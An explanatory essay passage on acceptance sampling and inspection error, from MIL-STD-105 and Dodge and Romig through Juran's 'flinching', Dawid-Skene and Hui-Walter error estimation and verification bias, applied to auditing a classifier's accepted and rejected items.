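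Quality Magazine dates the revisions of MIL-STD-105 from 1950 to 1989 and its cancellation to 1995. By then, civilian standards had been derived from it, including the international standard ISO 2859-1. The third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced one from 1999. It no longer includes an operating characteristic curve for each plan and instead explains how to calculate one. It also lets inspectors skip some lots when a supplier has a consistently good record. ISO recommends the standard for records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so applying it to a classifier's decisions would be a small extension. But its switching rules protect the buyer over a series of lots, so they don't help someone who audits a classifier once.

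US food inspection uses the same curves. Federal agriculture regulations define them in *7 CFR Part 43*, and the rules for food containers include a curve for every plan. Under one plan, an inspector examines 500 containers and accepts the lot if they have three defects or fewer. The curve shows that lots with 0.1 defects per 100 containers pass about 99% of the time, and lots with 1 defect per 100 pass 26% of the time. Unlike farmers in Chicago in 1860, a cannery can read its chance of rejection off the curve before shipping anything.

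### What a clean sample supports

Auditors often want to turn a sample without any defects into a claim about the whole lot. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance that n random items are all good is (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, this chance is 5.1% for 58 items and 4.8% for 59. So if 5% or more of the lot were defective, a random sample of 59 would include a defective item at least 95% of the time. If all 59 are good, the auditor can therefore claim "under 5% defective" at 95% confidence. Claiming "under 1%" at the same confidence requires 299 items, all good. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same sample sizes, 60 and 300, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

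This doesn't mean the lot has a 95% probability of having under 5% defects. That probability also depends on how common bad lots are, information Dodge and Romig chose not to use. If nearly every lot from some source is bad, most of those that pass will be bad too.

The rule also rejects many good lots. A lot with 1% defects meets the "under 5%" claim, but a sample of 59 from it will be clean only 55% of the time. An auditor who wants to allow for one defect needs 93 items and must decide this before sampling. Drawing 59, finding a defect and then continuing to 93 gives a bad lot two chances to pass, so the real risk of passing it is higher than 5%. Two-stage plans account for the second chance in their calculations.

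*Statistical Quality Control* attributes many sampling plans that allow no defects to the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. A lot with 2% defects would still produce a clean sample of 59 about 30% of the time. Among a million accepted items, a 2% defect rate would mean 20,000 mistakes.

### A classifier produces two lots

An auditor can apply these plans to a classifier by treating the items it accepted as one lot and the items it rejected as another. Among the accepted items, a defect is one that fails the intended standard. Among the rejected items, a defect is one that meets it. The auditor needs a random sample from each lot and a tolerance for defects in each.

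The classifier from the first section caught 40 of 50 bad items and wrongly rejected 57 of 950 good ones. Given 100,000 items in the same proportions, it would accept 90,300, including 1,000 bad ones, and reject 9,700, including 5,700 good ones. Only 1.1% of the accept stream is defective, so a plan with n = 125 and c = 3 would pass it about 95% of the time. In the reject stream, where a defect is a good item wrongly rejected, the defect rate is 59%, so an auditor who drew 125 items would expect to find about 73 good ones.

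An auditor who checks only accepted items cannot learn what share of good items the classifier rejects, however many they check. Suppose the owner changed the classifier to also reject a random half of the items it now accepts. The accept stream would shrink to 44,650 good items and 500 bad ones, but it would still be 1.1% defective, so a sample from it would look the same as before. The classifier would now reject 53% of all good items instead of 6%.

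The same 5,700 mistakes make up 59% of everything rejected and 6% of everything good, which is the false rejection rate. A sample from the reject stream is enough to estimate only the 59%. Estimating the false rejection rate requires evidence from both streams. Owners should be careful about which figure they set a tolerance for, because when nearly all incoming items are good, most rejected items can be good even if the false rejection rate is low.

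### What the calculations assume

The formula holds only if the sample is random. Dodge and Romig (1941) describe numbering the parts, mixing numbered chips in a bowl and drawing chips to decide which parts to inspect. Complaints and appeals aren't a random sample of rejected items, because people choose which decisions to contest. An auditor who reads only the borderline cases may learn a lot about the classifier's threshold, but can't use the 59-item rule.

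Random selection doesn't help much if a lot mixes very different items. Suppose a filter rejects 10,000 documents, 400 of them from one publisher, and half of those 400 are good. If the other rejections are all correct, only 2% of the reject stream is defective, so the claim "under 5%" is true even though the filter is wrong about half of that publisher's rejected documents. A sample of 59 would include only two or three of the publisher's documents on average. Dodge and Romig advised against combining batches that were likely to differ in quality, and an auditor who suspects one source should sample it separately.

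The plans also need a settled definition of a defect. Some of Bell's requirements were numerical, such as the minimum brightness of a lamp, but Dodge and Romig also allowed inspectors to judge parts by "accepted standards of good workmanship", which leaves much of the standard unstated. Inspectors can disagree about what that phrase requires, as they could about "reasonably dry" corn. The operating characteristic curve would not show why they disagree, because it gives the chance of accepting a lot for a given share of defects, whatever the inspector counts as a defect. Similarly, when an auditor is looking for the unstated criteria a classifier applies, people need to agree on what makes a rejection wrong before the percentages mean anything.

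Dodge and Romig also assumed that the inspector never misses a defect. Real inspectors miss some defects and reject some good items, so the true risks can differ from the calculated ones.

Another assumption fails when testing destroys the items, because the buyer then receives only the untested ones. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, examined ISO 2859-2, the part of the series for isolated lots. For a lot of 90 items and a limit of 2% defects, the standard calls for testing 50 and allowing no defects. Even one defective item among the 40 untested is 2.5%, which is over the limit. Bernburg and Klauenberg put the chance of at least one such defect at 44% after a clean sample. They assumed that every possible number of defects in the lot was equally likely, and a buyer with good reason to trust the supplier would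 calculate a lower risk. Their own tables set the number of items to leave untested, which is only five for lots of 50 to 98 items. Reading a rejected document doesn't destroy it, so audits of classifiers rarely face this problem.

### Deming's objection

Deming argued that sampling is usually the wrong way to inspect the output of a stable process. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarizes his rule from *Out of the Crisis* that, under certain conditions, inspecting either everything or nothing costs the least.

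Suppose it costs 50 cents to inspect an item and $20 to deal with a defective one that gets through. Skipping inspection costs an average of 20 cents per item if 1% are defective and $1 if 5% are, so inspecting saves money only at the higher rate. The break-even rate is the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a missed defect, here 2.5%. In a stable process, every item has the same chance of being defective, so whatever is cheapest for one item is cheapest for all of them.

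A sample can't improve on this, because in a stable process the number of defects in the sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Rejecting a lot for a bad sample is like expecting tails because a coin has just landed tails several times. *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example with lots of 50 from a process that makes 4% defects. The inspector checks five items from each lot and rejects the lot if any is defective. This rejects 18.5% of lots, and the accepted ones still have 3.6% defects. The improvement comes entirely from the five items known to be good, since the uninspected items in the rejected lots are about as good as those in the accepted lots.

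The objection no longer holds when quality varies from lot to lot. The next table uses the costs above for lots of 1,000, with the plan n = 125 and c = 3. Inspectors check every item in any lot that fails, and replacing defective items costs nothing extra.

| Incoming lots | Inspect nothing | Inspect everything | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have 1% defects | $200 | $500 | $247 |
| All have 5% defects | $1,000 | $500 | $554 |
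| Half have 1%, half have 5% | $600 | $500 | $401 |

When all lots are alike, sampling costs more than the better of the other two policies, as Deming held. When good and bad lots arrive unpredictably, sampling is the cheapest of the three because it helps to tell them apart. Dodge and Romig made a similar point in 1929. They thought inspection "could often be safely dispensed with" if quality varied only by chance, but that failures by workers or machines were bound to occur from time to time. Baudin (2017) likewise lists detecting changes in a supplier's performance as one possible purpose of checking incoming parts.

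Inspecting all of a classifier's decisions would mean having a person review each one, which removes most of the reason for automating them. Inspecting none might be sensible if the classifier's error rates were low and stable, but an update to the model or a new source of documents can change those rates, and an owner who has stopped sampling may not notice. The owner also can't apply Deming's rule without a rough estimate of how many decisions are wrong, and a random sample is usually the easiest way to get one.

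## Inspection error, from the 1930s: when the inspector is wrong

Dodge and Romig's calculations assume an inspector who recognizes every defect and never rejects a good item. Joseph Juran, an engineer who started out in the inspection department of Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing company, published an article on inspectors' errors in 1935. *Studies on Some Error Prone Attribute Sampling Inspection Plans* (Chakravartty, 2023) names Juran first among those who brought imperfect inspection into the theory of sampling.

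Most inspection errors are oversights, but one kind, which Juran called flinching, is more or less deliberate. An inspector gets a reading slightly outside the limit and writes down one slightly inside it. The inspector may think the limit is too strict, want to avoid an argument with the production department, or doubt that the instrument is accurate enough to reject an item over such a small difference.

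Flinching is visible in inspection records. Suppose corn passes at up to 15.5 percent moisture, one of the old limits for No. 2 corn, and an inspector has recorded these hypothetical counts.

| Moisture | Loads expected from a smooth curve | Loads recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 54 | 54 |
| 15.5% | 52 | 115 |
| 15.6% | 50 | 6 |
| 15.7% | 47 | 28 |
| 15.8% | 44 | 44 |

Moisture varies continuously, so the counts should change gradually from one reading to the next, but they spike at the 15.5% limit and fall short just above it. The 63 extra loads at 15.5% equal the 44 missing from 15.6% plus the 19 missing from 15.7%. The inspector therefore seems to have passed 88% of loads at 15.6%, 40% at 15.7% and none at 15.8%. The applied limit is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points above the stated one, and the difference is an unstated tolerance.

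Farmers who dry their corn until it just passes would also produce a spike at 15.5% and a shortage beyond it, even if the inspector recorded every reading honestly. To check, an auditor can have a second person remeasure samples from the loads recorded at 15.5%, without telling that person the first reading. If the inspector flinched, more than half of the samples should measure 15.6% or 15.7%. Even then, the owner has to decide whether to correct the inspector or raise the limit, since slightly wetter corn may keep just as well.

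None of this is possible if the organization kept only passes and failures, or only an average. Deming warned in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that a mean and standard deviation can rarely replace the measurements. He also noted that the observer's name or the date may turn out to be important data. With names, an auditor can plot each inspector's readings separately and see which inspectors flinch.

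### How often inspectors are wrong

When inspectors judge by eye, there are no readings to plot, so researchers give them items whose condition is already known and count the mistakes. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little better than the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. If 100 of 1,000 parts were defective, inspectors with these error rates would reject 85 bad parts and 315 good ones.

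Inexperience is unlikely to explain this. See's earlier slides, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), describe a plan to use people who had inspected parts routinely for at least a year and to train them to 90% accuracy before the test.

So many false alarms are unusual. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that manufacturing inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good items. It gives typical error rates of 20% to 30%, with rates as low as one in 1,000 mainly for very simple tasks. The typical range comes from a 1975 source, but See's review of research since the 1950s also found it common. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* gives a worse estimate, with inspectors detecting 50% to 80% of defective machined products. It warns that these misses matter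 when a factory trains a classifier on inspectors' decisions, because the model then learns from defective parts labelled as good.

Errors also rise during a shift. In *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance*, Purswell and Hoag cite a two-hour experiment by Mackworth on sustained attention, in which the error rate rose from 15.7% in the first half hour to 28.0% in the last. Because error rates vary this much, an auditor should measure the errors of the inspectors doing the work rather than use a figure from another task.

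Published rates can also have different denominators. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Computer Vision for Food Inspection* discusses a test of an automated system on 4,304 food packages, 209 of them defective. The system missed three defective packages, which is 0.07% of all the packages, the published figure, but 1.4% of the defective ones, which is the miss rate.

### Why inspectors miss rare defects

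Inspectors tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. Attention lapses when there is little to find, but a perfectly attentive inspector could show the same pattern. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) uses a theory that treats an inspector's ability to tell good items from bad ones separately from how much evidence the inspector requires before rejecting an item. That requirement depends on the share of defects the inspector expects and on the costs of passing a bad item and rejecting a good one.

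Suppose each item gives the inspector an impression of badness that varies from item to item along a normal curve. Defective items average d standard deviations higher than good ones, and a share p of items is defective. The inspector's cheapest policy is to reject an item when the impression exceeds

cutoff = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

As p falls, the cutoff rises. With d = 2 and equal costs, the policy gives these error rates.

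| Share of items that are defective | Defects missed | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The inspector's eyesight is the same in every row. When only 1% of items are defective, an inspector who wants to make the fewest mistakes has little reason to reject anything. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff for the bottom row is the same as for the top row, and the inspector misses only 16% of defects but rejects 16% of good items.

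Real inspectors don't calculate cutoffs, but Embrey's laboratory experiments suggest they can shift them in the right direction. Participants adjusted appropriately to a new defect rate between sessions if they got feedback, and to a change within a session if someone warned them. Drury adds that human inspection becomes ineffective when factories expect about one defect per million items, and that these factories watch for shifts in the manufacturing process instead. People who audit what a good classifier accepts face a similar difficulty, because nearly everything they read is fine.

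### The apparent defect rate

An inspector who makes both kinds of mistake will report a defect rate that differs from the true one. Let p be the true rate, m the share of defective items the inspector misses, and f the share of good items the inspector wrongly calls defective. An item gets called defective in one of two ways. It is defective and the inspector catches it, which has probability p × (1 − m), or it is good and the inspector raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p) × f. Adding these gives the apparent defect rate:

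apparent rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Chakravartty credits the formula to Freeman and colleagues, whose work on sampling inspection came out of Columbia University in the 1940s. If 1% of 10,000 items are defective, an inspector who misses 20% of defects and wrongly flags 2% of good items will flag 80 of the 100 defective items and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The apparent defect rate is then 2.78%, and only 29% of the 278 flagged items are defective.

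False alarms dominate here because good items outnumber defective ones 99 to 1. As defects become more common, misses matter more. The two errors cancel out when p = f/(f + m), which is 9.1% for this inspector. Lots below that rate look worse than they are, while lots above it look better. Chakravartty's figures show the same reversal. With 25% misses and 0.5% false alarms, a lot that is 0.5% defective appears to be 0.87% defective, and one that is 20% defective appears to be 15.4% defective.

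The same arithmetic applies to someone who reviews a classifier's decisions. Of the 9,700 rejected items in the previous section, 5,700 were good. A reviewer with the same error rates would call 5,586 of those good, along with 800 of the 4,000 bad ones. The reviewer would therefore report that 66% of rejections were wrong, when the true figure is 59%. Auditors can sometimes recover the true rate by inverting the formula, as the next section explains.

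### What errors do to a sampling plan

The binomial formula gives a sampling plan's performance with a fallible inspector when the apparent rate replaces the true rate. This table shows the results for the plan with n = 125 and c = 3, again with 20% misses and 2% false alarms.

| True defect rate | Apparent rate | Accepted by a perfect inspector | Accepted by this inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 100% | 76% |
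| 1% | 2.78% | 96% | 54% |
| 2% | 3.56% | 76% | 35% |
| 3% | 4.34% | 48% | 20% |
| 5% | 5.90% | 12% | 6% |

A producer who ships perfect lots now has about a quarter of them rejected, and the chance of acceptance for a lot with 1% defects falls from 96% to 54%. The buyer gets more protection than the plan was designed to give, but only by rejecting many good lots. If an inspector instead misses 20% of defects and raises no false alarms, defective lots pass more often. A lot with 5% defects appears to have 4% and passes 26% of the time instead of 12%.

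Purswell and Hoag compensate for missed defects by using larger samples. Their example needs 293 items per lot when inspectors detect 85% of defects and 415 when they detect 60%. Either sample is equivalent to about 249 items inspected perfectly. Inspectors in the example detect 85% of defects for half an hour after each break and 60% after that. Giving them five minutes off every half hour reduces inspection time by 55 minutes a day, but each inspector finishes 16.2 lots instead of 14.5 because the samples can stay small. Larger samples don't correct for false alarms, since they contain more good items to reject by mistake.

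Errors also undermine the rule that inspectors check every item in a failed lot, because Dodge and Romig assumed that this would remove all the defects. In a lot of 1,000 with 50 defects, the inspector in the table would leave 10 of them behind and discard 19 good items, so the lot would still be about 1.1% defective. In 1975, Kenneth Case, G. Kemble Bennett and J. W. Schmidt derived formulas for average outgoing quality, the average share of defective items in what the buyer receives, when inspectors make both kinds of mistake. Chakravartty notes that this work covered nine schemes for dealing with the defective items inspectors find. Other researchers extended the analysis to double, sequential and continuous sampling.

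### Several inspectors per item

A common response to unreliable inspectors is to use more of them. According to a column in the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, which cites Juran's handbook for the first estimate, one visual inspection of every item is about 87% effective and three are 99.7% effective. Multiplying the chances of a miss gives a similar result, since 0.13 × 0.13 × 0.13 is about 0.2%, or 99.8% effectiveness. The multiplication is valid only if the inspectors' misses are independent, and it ignores false alarms.

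Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) studied both kinds of error in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*. In their plans, inspectors examine the same items without knowing each other's verdicts. An item passes under a majority rule if more than half the inspectors accept it, and under a unanimity rule only if all of them do.

One correct way to calculate a group's chance of accepting a lot is to combine the inspectors' verdicts on each item first, calculate the group's miss and false-alarm rates, and put those into the apparent-rate formula. They had to reject the shortcut of calculating each inspector's chance of accepting the lot and combining those chances as if they were independent, because the inspectors look at the same sample. Five perfect inspectors would always agree, so they should accept a lot exactly as often as one does. For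 a lot with 1% defects and the plan above, one perfect inspector's chance of accepting is about 0.96, but the shortcut raises that to the fifth power and gives only about an 83% chance that all five accept.

With m and f the same for all five inspectors, a defect gets through under the unanimity rule only if everyone misses it, which has probability m^5. But a good item is rejected if anyone raises a false alarm, which has probability 1 − (1 − f)^5. Under the majority rule, either mistake happens only if at least three inspectors make it. Here are the results for the lot with 1% defects.

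| | One inspector | Majority of five | Unanimity of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects missed | 20% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Good items rejected | 2% | 0.008% | 9.6% |
| Apparent defect rate | 2.78% | 0.95% | 10.5% |
| Chance of accepting the lot | 54% | 97% | under 0.1% |

The majority rule almost restores the 96% that a perfect inspector would give, while the unanimity rule catches nearly every defect but makes the plan unusable. Maisano and colleagues found the same contrast in an example with five invented inspectors of differing skill and 15-garment lots of luxury clothing. The majority rule stayed close to the error-free curve even with false-alarm rates of 6% to 30% and miss rates of 5.5% to 44.5%. Unanimity came close only when errors were small. It made little difference whether the group combined verdicts garment by garment or let each inspector judge the whole lot first.

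These results assume that the inspectors make mistakes independently, and Maisano and colleagues caution that inspectors who tend to misjudge the same type of flaw do not. Suppose all five inspectors learned to reject a harmless blemish that appears on 2% of good items. Each still has a false-alarm rate of 2%, but all five now reject the same good items, so both rules reject them too. If their misses remain independent, the majority rule gives an apparent rate of 2.9% and accepts the lot about 50% of the time, slightly less often than one inspector alone.

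Majority voting can lower the detection rate for defects that are hard to see. In See's preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. If each of five inspectors independently catches 90% of one type and 10% of another, a majority vote will catch 99% of the first and less than 1% of the second. Rejecting an item whenever any inspector objects would catch 41% of the second type, but would also raise many more false alarms.

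See tested a more limited form of second opinion as well, in which another inspector re-examined only the items that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. The preliminary slides suggested that this might improve accuracy, but in the final results it was neither effective nor efficient. The design is limited because the second inspector never sees mistakes that the first made with high confidence.

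A whole trade can share a doubtful criterion, as happened with solder joints. *Solder Joint Failure Detection* (Keller, 1989) examined joints that had failed in military missile systems and commercial communication products. Inspectors had been following published industry and military criteria, judging joints by brightness, smoothness and other surface features. This had proved neither effective nor efficient, and their judgments varied widely. A majority vote would have reduced the variation, but inspectors who all look for a bright, smooth surface still can't tell whether a dull joint will hold.

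## Estimating error without an answer key, from the late 1970s

See could count inspectors' mistakes because someone had already established the condition of all 140 parts. Most organizations have no set of items whose condition is already known. Doctors can't operate on every patient to check a test result, and experts who inspect solder joints judge them partly by their own habits. Rejected items are especially hard to check because few owners look at them again.

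Between 1978 and 1983, medical statisticians published several ways to estimate error rates without an answer key. Each method replaces the missing answers with assumptions, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well those assumptions hold.

### Correcting an observed rate

In the simplest case, an auditor already knows how often an inspector makes mistakes, perhaps from a small and expensive trial, and wants to know what share of a larger batch is good. The inspector's passes include most of the good items and some of the bad ones:

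observed pass rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

The true rate is the share of items that are good. The true-pass rate is the share of good items that the inspector passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad items that the inspector passes. This is the previous section's apparent-rate formula, written for passes instead of defects. Rogan and Gladen solved it for the true rate in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

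true rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

If an inspector passes 78% of a batch, and passes 95% of good items and 30% of bad ones, the true share of good items is (0.78 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 74%. Out of 1,000 items, the inspector passed about 702 of the 738 good ones and 78 of the 262 bad ones. The same formula corrects the estimate from the reviewer in the previous section, who reported that 66% of a classifier's rejections were wrong. That reviewer recognized 98% of good items and mistook 20% of bad ones for good, so the corrected figure is 59%, which matches the true rate.

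The correction divides by the gap between the two rates, so a small gap magnifies any error in the observed pass rate. The next table assumes that 74% of items are good, that the auditor knows the inspector's error rates exactly, and that the inspector judges a random sample of 400.

| True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Expected pass rate | 95% margin on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 78% | ±6 points |
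| 80% | 40% | 70% | ±11 points |
| 60% | 50% | 57% | ±48 points |

The inspector in the bottom row gives the auditor almost no information. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that no other formula would help, because an inspector with equal rates passes the same share of items no matter how many are good.

Mistakes about the inspector's error rates also change the corrected rate. If the inspector in the first example passes 90% of good items instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 80% instead of 74%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* therefore requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the application at hand. Accuracy estimates can be hard to transfer even within one project. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, people reviewed recordings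 of machine vibration for faults. Their false-positive rate was 58% on a blind test of hard cases, but the researchers corrected each group of recordings separately, assuming a rate of only 5% to 10% for groups with clear sounds and 15% to 30% for a group with many borderline ones.

The formula can give an impossible result. If the first inspector had passed 25% of a batch, the estimated true rate would be −8%. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, describes a rate below zero or above one as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A small sample can also produce such a result by chance. A plausible result doesn't show that the assumed rates are right, which matters now that researchers apply the same correction to language-model graders.

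### Learning error rates from disagreement

If nobody knows the inspectors' error rates, an auditor can try to infer them from how often the inspectors disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records, where the patient's true condition was unavailable. Their method needs several raters who judge the same items. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to combine people's ratings of boredom and confusion in video clips, sets it out in four steps:

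1. Guess the correct label for each item from the raters' labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to work out again which label is most likely for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle or a set number of rounds is over.

Step 3 gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. Suppose that after one round, 80% of items appear good and three raters have these estimated rates.

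| Rater | Passes good items | Passes bad items | Verdict on one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | reject |
| B | 80% | 40% | pass |
| C | 60% | 50% | pass |

The probability that an item is good and gets these three verdicts is 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.0192. The probability that it is bad and gets them is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.0360. The item therefore has a 35% chance of being good, although two of the three raters passed it. When the auditor recalculates each rater's error rates in the next round, the item counts as 0.35 of a good item and 0.65 of a bad one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the same alternating steps for combining labels from several language models.

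Verdicts from three raters can contain enough information to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. Three raters can produce eight patterns of pass and reject. The shares of items with each pattern must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of good items. With only two raters, there are three independent figures and five unknowns, so many different sets of error rates would fit the verdicts equally well.

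Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates using only two tests. An auditor applies both tests to two populations that differ in how common the condition is. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns: four error rates and the share of each population that has the condition. Each population supplies three independent figures, which gives the auditor six figures for estimating the six unknowns.

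Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on people from a school district and a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Few people in the school district had tuberculosis, so when the tests disagreed, the positive one was probably a false alarm. Most people in the sanatorium had it, so the negative test had probably missed a case. Hui and Walter's estimates imply that about 12 of the 13 disagreements in the school district were false alarms and about 60 of the 68 in the sanatorium were missed cases. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%.

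Unusually, the estimated miss rates could be checked against confirmed cases. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The differences between these rates and the estimates are well within sampling error. This group could not be used to check the estimated false-alarm rates, because everyone in it had tuberculosis.

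### Assumptions behind the estimates

These methods assume that raters do better than chance, which is usually a safe assumption. Without it, the auditor could swap the labels "good" and "bad" throughout, change the error rates to match, and fit the verdicts equally well.

They also assume that every good item is equally likely to be rejected and every bad item equally likely to be passed. Borderline items often violate this. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds a difficulty for each item to the model.

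The most demanding assumption is that the raters' mistakes are independent once the item's true condition is fixed. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less convincing in their own example, where both tests look for a skin reaction. The culture results suggest that assuming independence did little harm to their estimates of missed cases.

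Suppose 800 of 1,000 items are good, but 100 of those have a harmless blemish that all three raters have learned to treat as a defect. Each rater, independently of the others, passes 95% of unblemished good items and 5% of everything else. Given enough data, Dawid and Skene's method would sort the items into 700 that usually pass and 300 that usually fail, and its estimates would match these group sizes and pass rates.

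| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are good | 70% | 80% |
| Each rater's false rejection rate | 5% | 16% |
| Each rater's false acceptance rate | 5% | 5% |

The model fits the verdicts perfectly, so a statistical test of fit would find nothing wrong. More raters with the same training would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong figures. The method has recovered the raters' consensus without using the intended standard. Han and colleagues describe what their model infers as "consensus categories".

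In practice, shared errors can make these methods' estimates of error much too low. The methods are called latent-class models because they sort items into classes that nobody observes directly. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, gives results for three hearing tests that 666 people took. Researchers compared the model's estimates with a gold standard, a reference test they treated as correct.

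| Hearing test | False alarms, model | False alarms, gold standard | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model made all three tests look far better than they were. Spencer explains that, under widely applicable conditions, fitting such a model in effect defines the two classes so that the error rates are as small as possible, so the error rates measured against the true classes can only be larger. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, conclude that the estimates "have no basis" when the independence assumption fails, and caution against using the approach in practice.

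The same problem affected a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a poor grade. The researchers also had the registrar's records. Using only the answers, the model estimated that two of the questions missed about 1% to 2% of the people with a D or an F. The records showed that those questions missed about 25%. A likely reason is that graduates who had forgotten or wanted to hide a bad grade gave the same wrong answer each time, so the model classified them as having good grades.

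Statisticians have applied Hui and Walter's method to criminal trials, using 411 burglary and car theft cases for which researchers had a verdict from both the judge and the jury. The estimated rate at which judges convicted innocent defendants was zero, but its standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate means very little. Spencer raises the more basic problem that the correct verdict depends on the standard used. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it, the correct verdict is "not guilty" by the rules of evidence and "guilty" as a matter of fact. An error rate is meaningless until someone chooses between these standards, and no one can make that choice from the pattern of verdicts. Judges and juries also hear the same evidence, which could mislead both.

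### Testing the same item again

Factories often have one inspection machine instead of several raters. Danila, Steiner and MacKay (2010), in *Assessment of a Binary Measurement System in Current Use*, propose having the machine test each sampled part at least three times. The result a part usually gets is probably correct, so an occasional contrary result is probably an error.

Random sampling is inefficient when nearly all parts are good. If 95% are good, a random sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no bad parts, in which case it can't be used to estimate how often the machine passes bad parts. Danila and colleagues recommend sampling only parts that have already failed and combining the results with the factory's record of how many parts pass overall. In one of their examples, the machine passes 1% of bad parts and fails 2% of good ones, and 90% of all parts pass. Testing 81 failed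 parts six times each would give estimates of both error rates with standard errors of at most half a percentage point.

Repeated tests detect only mistakes that vary from one test to the next. A program that always returns the same verdict would appear to make no mistakes. OpenAI's coding test could reject a working pyreverse fix six times for lacking a particular function name, and this method would count the fix as faulty. Sampling only failed parts has a related weakness, since the sample will never include a bad part that the machine passes every time.

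An expert check can find such mistakes if the expert doesn't make them too. *Assessing a Binary Measurement System With Varying Misclassification Rates* (Danila, Steiner and MacKay, 2013) gives an example with invented data in which a test stand had failed 100 electronic components. A person examined them thoroughly and found that 32 were good. When the stand tested those 32 five more times, 22 passed every time. Retesting rejected items can therefore rescue many good ones, at least when the machine's errors are partly random.

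The expert examination also has to be very accurate. In a simulation, Danila and colleagues set both of the machine's error rates at 10% and the expert's at 2%. The machine's estimated false acceptance rate was about 16%, and a sample five times as large raised it to 17%. The estimate is too high because a good part that the expert wrongly calls bad passes most of its retests, and each pass looks like a false acceptance. The researchers suggest re-examining parts where the expert disagrees with nearly all the retests.

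That remedy doesn't work if the expert makes the same mistake every time. Danila and colleagues point out that one can then redefine a good part as any part the expert accepts. The resulting error rates measure only agreement with the expert.

### Verification bias

An auditor with a trustworthy reference judgment can still get the wrong error rates by using it on an unrepresentative set of items. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually confirm only positive results, so nobody learns how many ill people tested negative. Filter owners more often have the opposite problem, with rejected items going unchecked. When an item's verdict affects its chance of being checked, error rates calculated only from checked items suffer from verification bias.

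Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. For each verdict, the auditor finds the share of good items among those checked and applies it to the unchecked items with the same verdict. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this works only if the choice of what to check depends on nothing about the item except its verdict. If reviewers check only rejected essays whose authors complained, the correction will wrongly apply that group's share of good essays to the other rejected essays.

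The correction can't supply a share for a verdict that nobody checked, so the auditor still needs a sample from each stream.

### A two-stream audit

Suppose a classifier has accepted 9,000 items and rejected 1,000. An auditor draws 200 at random from each group and has a reviewer judge them without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

| | Accept stream | Reject stream |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,000 | 1,000 |
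| Items rechecked | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions found | 4 | 30 |
| Items that each rechecked one represents | 45 | 5 |
| Estimated wrong decisions | 180 false acceptances | 150 false rejections |

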